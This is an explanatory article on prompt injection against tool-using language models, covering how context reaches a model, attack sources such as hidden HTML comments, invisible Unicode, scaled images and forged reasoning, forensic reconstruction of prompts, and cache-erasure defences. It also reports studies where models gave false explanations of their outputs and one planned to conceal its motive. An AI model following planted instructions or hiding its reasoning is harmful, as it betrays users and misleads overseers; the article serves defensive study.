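# Prompt injection and context boundaries in tool-using language models: what the model has actually seen

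## How text reaches a tool-using model and how prompt injection exploits it

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes a likely continuation. Developers connect such models to tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment system, and call the combination an agent because it can request a page, process it and take another step without a person directing each one. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page all reach the model through a single input. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this by getting the model to follow text from a less trusted source as if it came from a more trusted one.

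OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, has for three years ranked prompt injection that arrives through tools as the top risk for language-model applications, according to *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract sensitive information by sending an email, without the victim having to click on anything.

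### Tokens, roles and the chat template

Before a model processes text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a number. A token is often a whole common word or a piece of a rarer one. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. The context window is the sequence of tokens a model can use when it computes its next output. A conversation from last week affects that output only if software copies it, or a summary of it, into the window.

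Applications usually store a session as a list of messages, each with a role: system, user, assistant, reasoning or tool. The role marks whose text the message is meant to be. Before each call to the model, a chat template joins the messages into one sequence and puts special tokens around each one, such as markers that open and close the user's turn. Each model family has its own template. The exact token sequence given to the model, after any edits and truncation, is called the rendered prompt.

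Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe what these labels are for. A user tag marks external and possibly hostile text that needs a response. Assistant and reasoning tags mark the model's own earlier output, which it should trust and continue. A tool tag marks outside content that the model should use but never obey.

The markers are fairly hard to forge. A special token has its own number in the vocabulary, and careful software encodes the same characters as ordinary text when they appear in a web page. But how a marker affects the model's treatment of the words after it depends on training. Tool text passes through the same layers and weights as the developer's instructions.

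### One pass through the tool loop

Suppose a company runs a bookkeeping agent, and an employee asks it to check a supplier's web page for the current payment terms and then pay the invoice in the inbox. The harness, the software that runs the model's tools and manages its history, combines the system text, the tool descriptions and the request into a prompt. The model outputs a tool call, which names a function and gives its arguments. Here the function fetches a web page, and the argument is the page's address. The call is only text in an agreed format. The harness parses it, fetches the page, appends the contents to the history under the tool role and sends the longer history back to the model. The model may then make another call, to open the invoice or make the payment, or give a final answer.

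He and colleagues write the loop formally. At step *t* the agent's context is

H(t) = (T, A(1) … A(t−1), O(1) … O(t−1))

where T is the user's task, the A's are the agent's past actions and the O's are observations, meaning whatever the tools returned. The model samples its next action A(t) from a probability distribution that depends on the whole of H(t). The harness runs the calls in A(t) and adds the results, O(t), to form H(t+1). An action that contains no tool call ends the run. Someone who controls a single observation can therefore shift the distribution for every later action, without access to the user's request, the system text or the model's weights.

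In the invoice case, an attacker has planted a passage in the supplier's page. The session begins with 2,000 harmless tokens, which contain the system text, tool descriptions, the request, the first tool call and the opening of the page. The next 100 tokens are the planted passage, which is worded as a payment notice and directs the agent to pay into a different account. Another 30,000 tokens follow, containing the rest of the page, the invoice, old correspondence with the supplier, and the model's own reasoning and tool calls. The injected passage is about 0.3 per cent of the 32,100-token session, and the agent decides where to send the money only near the end of the session.

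The employee could open the same page and notice nothing wrong. A page's styling can make text invisible in a browser, while a chatbot agent commonly processes the underlying HTML or a simplified version of it (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026, *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*).

### Attention, prefill and the KV cache

Inside the model, tokens influence one another through attention. At each layer the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, it compares that token's query with the key of every token up to and including *i*, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions:

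output(i) = Σ a(i, j) · v(j), over all j ≤ i, with a(i, j) proportional to exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d)

Here *d* is the length of a key. The condition j ≤ i means that a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. From the second layer up, a token's key and value already reflect what it drew on in the layers below. Token 20,000 in the invoice session may therefore belong to an innocent email and still carry information from the injected passage. Some models limit certain layers to recent tokens, but information can still reach later tokens by passing through intermediate ones over several layers.

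Prefill is the stage in which the model processes the entire rendered prompt, largely in parallel, before it produces any output. It then generates one token at a time. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as new ones arrive, so the serving software stores them in the KV cache, and the model reads them from there for each new token instead of recomputing them. Many providers also keep the cache between calls and reuse it when the new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. This suits the tool loop because every call repeats the history and adds a little at the end.

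In the invoice agent's case, the model computed KV cache entries for 30,000 later tokens while the injected passage was in its window, so deleting the passage afterwards can leave traces. The rendered prompt is therefore only part of what determines the next output. The full working state includes the prompt, the KV cache, any reasoning the harness retains, and any summary that has replaced earlier text. Replacing text with a summary in this way is called compaction.

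### Direct and indirect injection

The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. The applications attacked at that time pasted a user's text beneath a developer's instruction, such as a request to translate it. A user could often get the model to follow a new instruction by typing it in place of the expected text. This is direct prompt injection, in which the attacker supplies the user's input.

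Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023. The attacker places prompts in material that an application is likely to retrieve, and never addresses the model directly. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list the usual sources: documents, web pages, emails, code repositories and tool results, whose text the application itself later adds to the prompt. Ye and colleagues cite a demonstration in which an attacker needed only an emailed invitation to locate a target, extract data and switch on a boiler.

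Direct and indirect attacks also have different victims. In a direct attack the user works against the developer, while in an indirect attack an outsider works against the user, using whatever permissions the user has granted to the agent.

He and colleagues also distinguish injections that need a tool the user's task does not from those that only change an argument in a call the agent was going to make anyway. An agent that should only summarise email but ends up sending money is an example of the first kind, which a developer can limit by withholding the payment tool. The second kind is harder to defend against. In the invoice attack, for example, the agent needs the payment tool to do its job, and the attacker wants to change the account number in the call.

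Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often confuse the two. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang reserve the term "jailbreaking" for inducing a model to violate its safety policies, whereas prompt injection makes a model or application treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. Paying a supplier violates no safety policy, so even a model that reliably refuses to explain how to build a weapon has no safety-policy reason to refuse the payment.

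The two can still occur together. Yang and colleagues needed both to extract fictitious personal data from a chatbot, because the model often refused a plain request to leak the data even after the injection had redirected it. A good score on refusing harmful requests is therefore not evidence that a model resists injection.

### What the comparison with SQL injection gets right

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on websites that join a visitor's text to a database command. The attacker types characters that close the data field and begin a new command. The analogy is useful because it identifies the fault as the joining of trusted and untrusted strings. Developers can then see that they need to check which strings reach the prompt and who can write them.

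The comparison with SQL injection is misleading about the cure. A web developer can send the database a command with blanks in it and supply the values separately. The database parses the command first, so no value can alter its structure. A language model has no such parsing stage. As Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". Role markers make the model more likely to treat the text between them as data, but they don't guarantee it as the database's blanks do.

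There is also no fixed set of dangerous characters to strip out. An example injection from He and colleagues got past PromptArmor, a published filter. It was worded throughout as a routine company procedure and contained no phrase about ignoring instructions.

A deeper difference is that a value in a database query never needs to influence what the command does, but a web page often should influence what an agent does. In an example from He and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read a page and then email Alice if it is in English and Bob if it is not. The page's language should determine whether the agent emails Alice or Bob, but nothing on the page should cause it to email Carol.

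In the extreme case, a user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that strangers can edit. He et al. exclude this case from their defence because the user has let whoever writes the file decide what the agent does. Completely separating instructions from data would stop the attack on the invoice agent, but it would also prevent the agent from learning the payment terms it went to look up.

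### The published order of authority

Model developers have responded by publishing rankings of whose instructions take priority, and by training models to follow those rankings. OpenAI's ranking is part of its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level, and that when two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide to the company's documents, lists the levels in the December 2025 version as root, system, developer and user. Neither developers nor users can override the top two.

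The word "system" can be confusing. In many chat templates, the system role holds text from whoever built the application. In the Model Spec, that person is a developer and ranks below the system level.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. Two of the edits are relevant to agents. The list of risks now includes manipulation by third parties, and a principle about controlling and communicating side effects has moved from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it.

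Tool output does not appear among the four levels. Mowshowitz reported in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that an early version of the Spec ranked tools last and told the model to treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information. By that standard, the model should treat the notice on the supplier's page as information that may be worth reporting to the employee, not as an instruction to redirect a payment.

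Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its equivalent in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The principals are Anthropic, the operators who build on its platform, and the users of what they build. Operators can adjust and restrict what Claude does for users, within limits that Anthropic sets.

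Tool results, documents and search results are not principals, so the model is not obliged to follow a command just because it appears in one. The constitution relies more on judgement and less on fixed rules than the Model Spec does, but under both, a web page has no authority of its own to instruct the model.

Both documents describe intended behavior. The German site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic admits much the same about Claude in its preface.

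### How a model tells one speaker from another

A ranking can work only if the model can tell which text came from whom. To test this, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags, then trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag.

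They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights. With the correct tags, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning. With every tag removed, the figure was 83 per cent. When they wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, it was again 85 per cent, and the probability of "user" was only 2 per cent, so the style of the text had outweighed its label.

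That evidence comes from one conversation in one small model, and a classifier can pick up information that the model doesn't use. The behavioural tests by Ye and colleagues are therefore more important. The researchers asked agents with access to a file of secrets to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload the file. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker succeeds, was 26 per cent for gpt-oss-20b and between 0 and 2 per cent for every other model. When the page also contained a forged passage in the style of the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to between 56 and 70 per cent.

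In a parallel set of chat tests, rewording the forgeries to remove their characteristic style while keeping the argument cut their success rate from 61 to 10 per cent. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, at 60 and 63 per cent. In 1,000 further attempts to extract data from agents, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where measured role confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest.

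These tests used OpenAI's gpt-oss, o4-mini and GPT-5 families, so the percentages should not be assumed to hold for newer models. But a test on a later product is consistent with these results. Yang and colleagues tried two injection techniques on a chatbot running ChatGPT 5.3. A known technique, which imitates a completed task, succeeded in 4 of 136 attempts. A new one, which presents the conversation so far as a worked example, succeeded in 121 of 168, but it requires the attacker to guess roughly what the user will ask.

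Ye and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both results. A model can resist an injection because it identifies the text as tool output, or because the wording resembles attacks from its training. Only the first kind of resistance generalizes to new wording. If the invoice agent ignores a crude command to send money elsewhere, its developer still can't tell which kind of resistance the agent has.

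## Establishing what the model has seen

Suppose the invoice agent has paid the wrong account and the company wants to know why. An investigator first has to establish what text the model had in its context when it chose the account number. Four records are relevant, and any two of them can conflict.

| Record | Where an investigator finds it | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | The browser, chat window or log viewer a person looked at | Page comments, invisible characters, the model's full reasoning |
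| Transcript | The harness's stored history | Edits the model's provider makes after the request arrives |
| Rendered prompt | The server that runs the model, if it logs token numbers | Anything that only the KV cache carries |
| Working state | The memory of that server, often only briefly | Nothing, but few developers can inspect it |

Ye and colleagues print a chat window beside the string that the model received for the same conversation. They treat the string as all the information the model has apart from its weights, so deleting a turn leaves the model with no record of it. That holds only if the server reuses no KV cache entries computed before the deletion.

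### Text the model reads and a person does not

In July 2026 someone opened an issue on the GitHub page of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. On screen it was an ordinary bug report about keys with special characters, but the raw text also contained an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display. The comment told the project's duplicate-finding agent, by name, to run a shell command that would expose an access token.

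Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. About 3.4 per cent contained hidden text, but only 2,281 contained hidden text addressed to AI agents. Two thirds of those 2,281 were notes that projects had left for their own agents, and 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent. Hidden text in a log is therefore a reason to look closer, but weak evidence of an attack. When the researchers replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19 per cent of them. No model carried out any after the researchers stripped the HTML comments.

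The text a model receives from a web page depends on how the harness converts the page. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, confirmed 15,387 injections and found about 70 per cent of them in parts a browser does not render, such as headers, comments and metadata. They then ran 5,200 trials on 13 models, using four page formats. Compliance reached 8 per cent for smaller models when the page arrived as plain text, and fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the format kept the page's structure. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that shows a sentence came from a comment. An investigator who knows only the page's address can't tell which version the model read.

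Hidden comments also appear in files that an agent treats as instructions. *When Skills Lie* (2026) examines Skills, documents of recommended procedures that a user activates and the harness inserts into the prompt. The model receives the raw file, including comments that a person reviewing the formatted document doesn't see.

A PDF can show a person different text from the text a model extracts. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes malicious fonts that do this by changing the shape displayed for each character. An employee could read one account number on an invoice while the agent extracted another.

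Some characters are invisible. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested two ways of writing an instruction with them. One spells each letter as eight invisible binary digits, so a 12-character instruction becomes 96 characters. The other replaces each letter with its invisible counterpart from an obsolete block of Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters. Copying the text from the screen into a report may drop both kinds of invisible character without warning, so a log needs to contain the original characters.

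Many systems shrink large images before passing them to the model, which can change what the images show. The security firm Trail of Bits exploited this in several Google products. In one attack, described in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a user gives Gemini CLI a harmless-looking picture, the shrunken copy contains readable instructions, and the agent emails the user's calendar data to an attacker. The attack relied on a setting that approved every tool call without asking. Google's Vertex AI Studio made the problem worse by displaying the full-size picture while the model received the small one. The firm recommends limiting upload dimensions or, failing that, always showing the user the version the model receives.

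The amount of shrinking an attack needs depends on how the attacker makes the image. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated textured scenes containing text designed to be unreadable to models at 512 by 512 pixels but readable in a smaller copy. Across four commercial models, the attack worked in 58.75 per cent of cases at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.68 per cent at 128 and 5.60 per cent at 336. These rates are for these textured scenes, whereas Trail of Bits tuned individual pixels to each product's resizing algorithm.

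### Text a person sees and the model never receives

The log can also show more than the model received, usually because the harness shortens text to save space. It may cut a long tool result at a fixed length, while the link in the log opens the whole file. If a supplier's contract states its payment terms on page 80 and the harness passes on only the first 20 pages, the agent can truthfully report that it found no payment terms.

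Retrieval has a similar effect because a retrieval system splits documents into passages, scores each one against the question and puts only the highest-scoring few into the prompt. The interface may still list the entire document as attached, so nobody can tell from that list whether the model received a particular paragraph.

These omissions can make an agent look safer than it is. If a tester plants an injection in a part of the page that the harness cuts off, the agent will never receive it, and the tester may record a successful defence. Many of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found could be missed in a similar way. In their main web sample, 5,408 were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends along with a page. A harness that passes on only the page's body would drop them all.

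A person may read a summary of the model's reasoning that the model itself never receives, while the model receives the original reasoning, which the person can't read. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's interface returns at most a summary written by a different model, and many current Claude models return an empty reasoning field by default. The full reasoning travels in an encrypted field called the signature. When the harness sends the reasoning block back, Anthropic's server decrypts the signature and puts the original reasoning into the prompt. The server ignores any text that a developer adds to an empty reasoning field before returning it.

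### Server-side context editing

A provider can also remove text after the request has left the developer's machine. Anthropic's *Context editing* documents one such feature, in beta, which a developer can turn on to clear old tool results, earlier reasoning or both.

By default, the server starts clearing tool results when the prompt exceeds 100,000 input tokens. It removes the oldest results first and keeps the three most recent tool uses with their results. It replaces each cleared result with a short placeholder so the model can see that something was removed. The tool calls stay unless the developer chooses to clear them too, and the developer can exempt particular tools from clearing.

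The client (the developer's software) keeps the unmodified history and continues to send it. Late in a long invoice session, the transcript could still contain the supplier's page while the model received only a placeholder. The model might still have the call that fetched the page, its reasoning about the page and anything it wrote afterwards. A developer can also combine clearing with a memory tool. The model then gets a warning as the threshold approaches and can save notes before the page is cleared.

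Replacing a tool result with a placeholder also breaks the exact match needed to reuse the KV cache, so the server must process the prompt again from that point on. Later requests can reuse the newly cached version. Developers can set a minimum number of tokens to clear, and if the server can't clear that many, it leaves the results in place.

Whether earlier reasoning stays in the prompt depends on the model. According to Anthropic, reasoning from all previous turns is kept by default for Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, and all Fable and Mythos models.

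Older Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to 4.5, keep only the reasoning from the current turn. A tool loop counts as one turn, so these models keep their reasoning between tool calls until the user sends a new message.

If a developer turns on the option to clear reasoning but doesn't state how many turns to keep, the server keeps one turn on every model, including those that would otherwise keep everything. Clearing reasoning also invalidates the cache from the point where it is cleared.

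### Reconstructing the prompt and the working state

None of this can be recovered from a transcript alone, so the harness should log every request exactly as sent, including the system text, tool descriptions, settings and model version, and every response with its encrypted fields intact. It should store each tool result both as the raw data returned and as the text or image that went into the prompt. Fetching a page again later may not reproduce what the model saw, because the attacker may have changed the page.

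The log should also include any edits and token counts the provider reports, every summary or memory file the harness loaded, and the versions of the harness, chat template and tokeniser. Developers who run their own model can also save the token IDs and record which cached entries each call reused. The procedure is as follows.

1. Find the model call that produced the action. For the invoice agent, this is the call whose output contained the account number. The state of the session at the end may be quite different.
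2. Take the request logged for that call and apply the provider's edits. Anthropic reports how many tool uses it cleared and how many tokens they held, but the report does not name them. The investigator has to work out which ones went by counting from the oldest and skipping exempt tools.
3. Check which reasoning the provider kept. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the server drops reasoning blocks that a newly chosen model can't read, without raising an error. It does the same with some models' blocks when the conversation moves to an unlinked account. A response field called `input_transformations` lists the dropped blocks.
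4. Render the result with the right template and tokeniser, and compare its length with the provider's count. Anthropic's token-counting service gives the length before and after context editing. A discrepancy means that something is missing or that the count covers more than one call. In one example from Anthropic, adding up the usage figures after a web search gives 334,400 tokens, although the real context may be only 63,000.
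5. Search the rendered prompt for the suspect passage, using its original characters.
6. Go back to the first call that contained the passage. List everything retained from that call onwards that the model or server computed with the passage in the window: KV cache entries, reasoning, summaries and notes. These are the parts of the working state that the passage could have affected.

With a hosted model, the last two steps produce an estimate. Anthropic returns no raw reasoning, and the developer can't read the signature or some providers' compaction items. An investigator can show that the model wrote a block after the supplier's page arrived, but can't check whether the block mentions the new account.

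### Three meanings of "seen"

Someone who asks whether a model has "seen" a passage may be asking whether the passage was in its prompt, whether it influences the output, or whether the model can report it. Even a perfect reconstruction of the prompt from logs answers only the first question. The other two require experiments, and the three answers can differ.

Zhao and colleagues measured the difference between reporting and acting by placing their images on web pages that an agent had to navigate. An agent running Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 68 per cent of cases but took a relevant harmful action in 4 per cent. The figures for baseline images were 37 and 2 per cent. So the new images made the text much easier to read without making the agent much easier to hijack. The 4 per cent is a rough figure because the study covered two agents and recorded few harmful actions.

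An accurate report implies a narrow kind of influence. If the model can report what the image contains only because the text is there, the text has changed that report. The text may still have no effect on what the agent clicks.

### Measuring influence

A counterfactual test makes influence precise. The tester runs the model with a passage and without it, keeps everything else the same, and compares the probabilities of the possible outputs. If P is the distribution with the passage and Q the distribution without it, their total variation distance is

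TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, over all possible outputs y

The distance is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no outputs in common. It equals the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any single event, such as "the payment goes to the new account". A passage influences the model's response to a given request if the distance is above 0.

Here are some invented probabilities for the invoice agent's next action, after it has read the supplier's page and the invoice.

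| Next action | With the passage | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the account on the invoice | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Pay the account in the planted passage | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Ask the employee which account is right | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Stop without paying | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The differences add up to 0.46, so the distance is 0.23. Of that, 0.18 benefits the attacker, and the other 0.05 comes from extra runs in which the agent asks the employee, as the company would want. Total variation distance measures how much a passage changes behaviour, and the change can be harmless or even useful.

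A tester who set the model always to take its most likely action would miss this influence, because that action is the same in both columns. A tester who used ordinary sampling could also miss it, because five runs with the passage have a 37 per cent chance (0.82⁵) of including no payment to the attacker.

Suppose the tester asks the same agent for the invoice total, and it gives the right figure with probability 0.99 whether or not the passage is present. If the rest of the distribution also matches, the distance for that question is zero, even though the passage still shifts the payment decision by 0.23 in the same session. A null result therefore applies only to the question and context tested. A single non-zero distance is enough to show that a passage has some influence, but showing that it has none would require a zero distance for every request that might follow.

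Graves's tests of invisible instructions show that text with almost no effect in one prompt can determine the answer in another. He gave five models trivia questions with a different answer hidden in each. With no tools and no hint that hidden text existed, the models gave the hidden answer in at most 1.1 per cent of cases. With a tool for running code, the rate was still only 0 to 11 per cent. When the prompt also explained how to decode the invisible characters, the rate reached 98 to 100 per cent for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding. These highest figures don't measure everyday risk, because an attacker who controls only a web page usually can't add such an explanation to the system text.

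Complete answers vary too much to compare one by one, so testers usually sort them into categories, as the table does. This grouping can hide a difference between outputs, though it can't create one. For example, two payments to the correct account would count as the same action even if one also included a confidential note.

The hardest choice is what "everything else the same" should cover. If the tester deletes the planted passage but keeps the reasoning that the model wrote after reading it, the test measures only the passage's direct effect. The model may already have copied the new account number into its notes, so it would pay the attacker in both versions and the distance could be close to zero. To measure the full effect, the tester has to restart from the point where the passage arrived, with a fresh cache, and let the model regenerate everything after it. The tester should use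 recorded web pages and a dummy payment tool so that the reruns don't pick up changed pages or move money. Some defences make a similar comparison while the agent is working, before allowing a tool call.

### Whether models can report what is in their context

Asking the model what it has seen would take much less effort. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how far such answers can be trusted. They asked three openly available reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, using 50 questions for which one item was almost certain to appear in the answer. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out, either for a plausible reason or because of a declared hatred of humans.

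DeepSeek-R1 included the expected item in 99.7 per cent of its normal answers but in only 26.4 per cent after the hateful sentence was inserted. For the two Qwen models, the drop was nearly 92 percentage points. The total variation distance is at least as large as the difference in the probability of any one event, so the average distance for DeepSeek-R1 was at least about 0.73.

The researchers then asked each model why it had left the item out. The table gives the share of replies that acknowledged the inserted reason.

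| Model | Hateful reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Many of the other replies gave a specific but false explanation, for example that the list favoured a diversity of fields. The researchers asked the question after every altered run, including those where the item stayed on the list, so there was no omission to explain. That lowers the percentages somewhat, but it can't account for figures as low as 1 or 5 per cent.

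A model that fails to report a passage may still have access to it. In one DeepSeek-R1 transcript, the model recalled the real motive in its reasoning and planned how to conceal it before giving a false explanation. The system text described the model's reasoning as private, which may have encouraged the concealment. The sentence's placement also mattered. In a single case study, Hao and colleagues put a similar sentence in the user's message instead, and the model openly attributed the omission to the user's request.

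Ye and colleagues report that many models go further and, when writing their visible answer, deny that the reasoning block just before it exists, even though the block is still in the context and shaping that answer. They suggest that models may never learn to repeat their reasoning in the answer because training never rewards it. DeepSeek v4 and some Claude models are exceptions, and can recognise their reasoning and quote it in full.

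A provider's rules can also limit what a model reports. Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models may refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer. If the invoice agent correctly quotes an account number that appeared only in the planted passage, that is good evidence that the number reached its working state. The investigator still has to check the logs if the agent denies having read any such passage.

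## Deleting text from a running session

Suppose the company notices the planted passage while the invoice agent is still working. The 30,000 tokens after the passage contain useful work, so the developer wants to cut the 100 bad tokens and let the agent continue. Whether the cut removes the passage's influence depends on what the server does with the keys and values it computed for the later tokens.

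### Why later states still depend on the passage

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, divide the processed context into three parts:

x = p ⊕ e ⊕ s

The prefix p comes before e, the unwanted text to erase. The suffix s comes after e, and ⊕ concatenates the parts. In the invoice session, p has 2,000 tokens, e has 100 and s has 30,000.

Tokens can't draw on later ones, so nothing in the prefix depends on the passage and the server can keep those 2,000 cache entries.

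The cache entries for the 30,000 tokens after the deleted passage depend on that passage from the second layer up. Only the first-layer keys and values are unaffected, because they come from each token and its position alone. Even if a token gives the passage very little weight, its later-layer entries would be slightly different without the passage, because attention weights must add up to one and removing the passage redistributes them.

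The passage can therefore affect the next output in two ways. The model can attend to the passage's own entries or to suffix entries that it computed while the passage was visible. Removing the passage's entries prevents only the first. The derivation does not show how large the remaining effect is. It may change an answer or be too small to matter, and a counterfactual test can measure it.

### Recomputing, evicting and masking

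Developers use the word "delete" for several operations that leave the model in different states.

| Operation | Passage entries | Suffix entries |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the text and recompute | Gone | New, computed from the prefix and suffix alone |
| Evict the passage's entries | Gone | Unchanged |
| Mask the passage | Still in memory, but later tokens can't attend to them | Unchanged |
| Tell the model to ignore the passage | Unchanged | Unchanged |

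Only recomputing without the passage produces the same state as a prompt that never contained it, apart from rounding error. Evicting the passage and masking it have the same effect as each other, provided the remaining tokens keep their positions.

When a developer calls a hosted model, the server usually recomputes the later entries automatically. The harness sends a history without the passage, and a server that reuses only exact prefixes reprocesses everything from token 2,001 on, as it does after context editing. Contaminated entries remain on servers that keep later entries to save time or memory, for example when they evict old tokens during a long generation. Anyone who runs or buys access to such a server needs to know which row of the table applies.

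Another limit of recomputation, on any server, is that the suffix still includes whatever the agent wrote because of the passage. The server processes that text again along with everything else. Removing the text requires the model to regenerate its own output from the point where the passage arrived, as in a full counterfactual test.

### The cost of recomputing

Suppose the server has P tokens in its cache and has to compute entries for L more. Each new token attends to all P cached tokens, to the new tokens before it and to itself. The number of attention pairs, per layer and attention head, is

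Σ (P + i), for i = 1 to L, which equals L·P + L(L + 1)/2

For the invoice agent's suffix, P is 2,000 and L is 30,000. The first term is 60,000,000 and the second is 450,015,000, so recomputing takes about 510 million pairs. That is almost 2,500 times as many as processing a 100-token replacement for the passage, which would take 200,000 + 5,050, or about 205,000 pairs.

Keeping the prefix entries saves very little computation here. Processing the whole 32,000-token prompt takes about 512 million pairs, only 0.4 per cent more than recomputing the suffix. If the company had caught the passage when 1,000 tokens followed it instead of 30,000, recomputing the suffix would have taken 2.5 million pairs.

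Measured times differ far less than these counts. Li and colleagues timed full recomputation and their own method, which computes new entries only for the erased span. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and contexts of about 32,000 tokens, the test set took 664 seconds with full recomputation and 32 seconds with their method, which was about 21 times as fast. At 1,000 tokens, the times were 20.7 and 17.7 seconds.

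This is partly because the timings leave out the initial processing of the context but include reading the question and generating the answer, which both methods have to do. At 1,000 tokens, that shared work probably accounts for most of the measured time.

Attention is also only one part of the computation. The rest of each layer handles tokens separately, so 30,000 tokens need 300 times as much of this computation as 100 tokens. A graphics processor works on many tokens in parallel, so a batch of 100 leaves much of it idle, but it still has to read the model's weights from memory and start every operation. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Memory as a Cache*, encountered this fixed overhead in a different kind of model, in which a step took between 3.1 and 6.2 milliseconds almost regardless of context length.

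A delay of several seconds is acceptable when someone is cleaning up after an attack, but it is more of a problem for a system that discards stale or suspect text many times an hour, so researchers have looked for faster repairs.

### Repairing the cache without recomputing it

KVEraser leaves the contaminated suffix in place and tries to counteract its effect. It replaces the cache entries of the erased span with an equal number of new ones, called steering states, so every later token keeps its position. When a later token attends to the steering states, they should add roughly what a clean suffix would have contributed minus what the contaminated suffix contributes.

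A small add-on to the model generates the steering states from the prefix cache and the text of the erased span. It has about 0.6 per cent as many trainable parameters as the model. Li and colleagues trained the add-on to make the unmodified model produce the same continuation from the repaired cache as from a prompt without the span. They used 80,000 examples built from Wikipedia, then about 11,500 closer to the intended uses. The add-on does not read the user's next question, so one repair works for any number of later questions.

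The researchers compared it with four baselines. Full recomputation served as the reference for quality. Delete-and-shift removes the span's entries from the cache and adjusts the positions of the rest. Instruction-only forgetting leaves the cache unchanged and tells the model to ignore the span. Local suffix repair recomputes 15 per cent of the suffix, either just after the span or just before the question.

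In the controlled test, two sentences in a long text gave different numbers for the same key. The researchers erased the earlier sentence and asked the model for the number. With Qwen3-8B, KVEraser was almost perfect at every length from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, matching full recomputation. Its running time rose by 29.6 per cent over that range, while the time for full recomputation grew 17.6-fold.

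Two harder tests used data sets that were not used to train the add-on. The erased span was a misleading passage in a long document in one test, and a malicious skill file with instructions to pick the wrong tool in the other. The table shows the results for the methods that need less computation. Its controlled-test results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Correct number, 1K tokens (Llama) | Correct number, 32K tokens (Llama) | Wrong answers on 822 document questions (Qwen) | Wrong choices in 100 tool tasks (Qwen) | Attacker's tool chosen |
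|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete-and-shift | 0% | 3% | 329 | 72 | 53 |
| Instruction-only forgetting | 5% | 51% | 625 | 38 | 38 |
| Local repair after the span | 22% | 29% | 165 | 58 | 44 |
| Local repair before the question | 26% | 27% | 325 | 45 | 36 |
| KVEraser | 100% | 100% | 94 | 14 | 14 |

None of the simple methods reliably replaces recomputing. Telling the model to ignore the text worked better than evicting it in the tool test, but much worse on the documents. Some errors after eviction probably come from damage to the cache rather than from the erased content. In the number test, for example, Qwen3-8B often gave the right number along with others that matched neither sentence.

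Full recomputation did better than KVEraser on both harder tests, but took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long on the documents and 10.7 times as long on the tool tasks. In about half of KVEraser's 94 document errors, the model still answered from the erased passage. In all 14 of its tool errors, the model chose what the attacker wanted. Li and colleagues had selected injections that worked before erasure, so the attack success rate started at 100 per cent, and KVEraser cut it to 14 per cent. A developer who needs the malicious file to have no effect still has to recompute.

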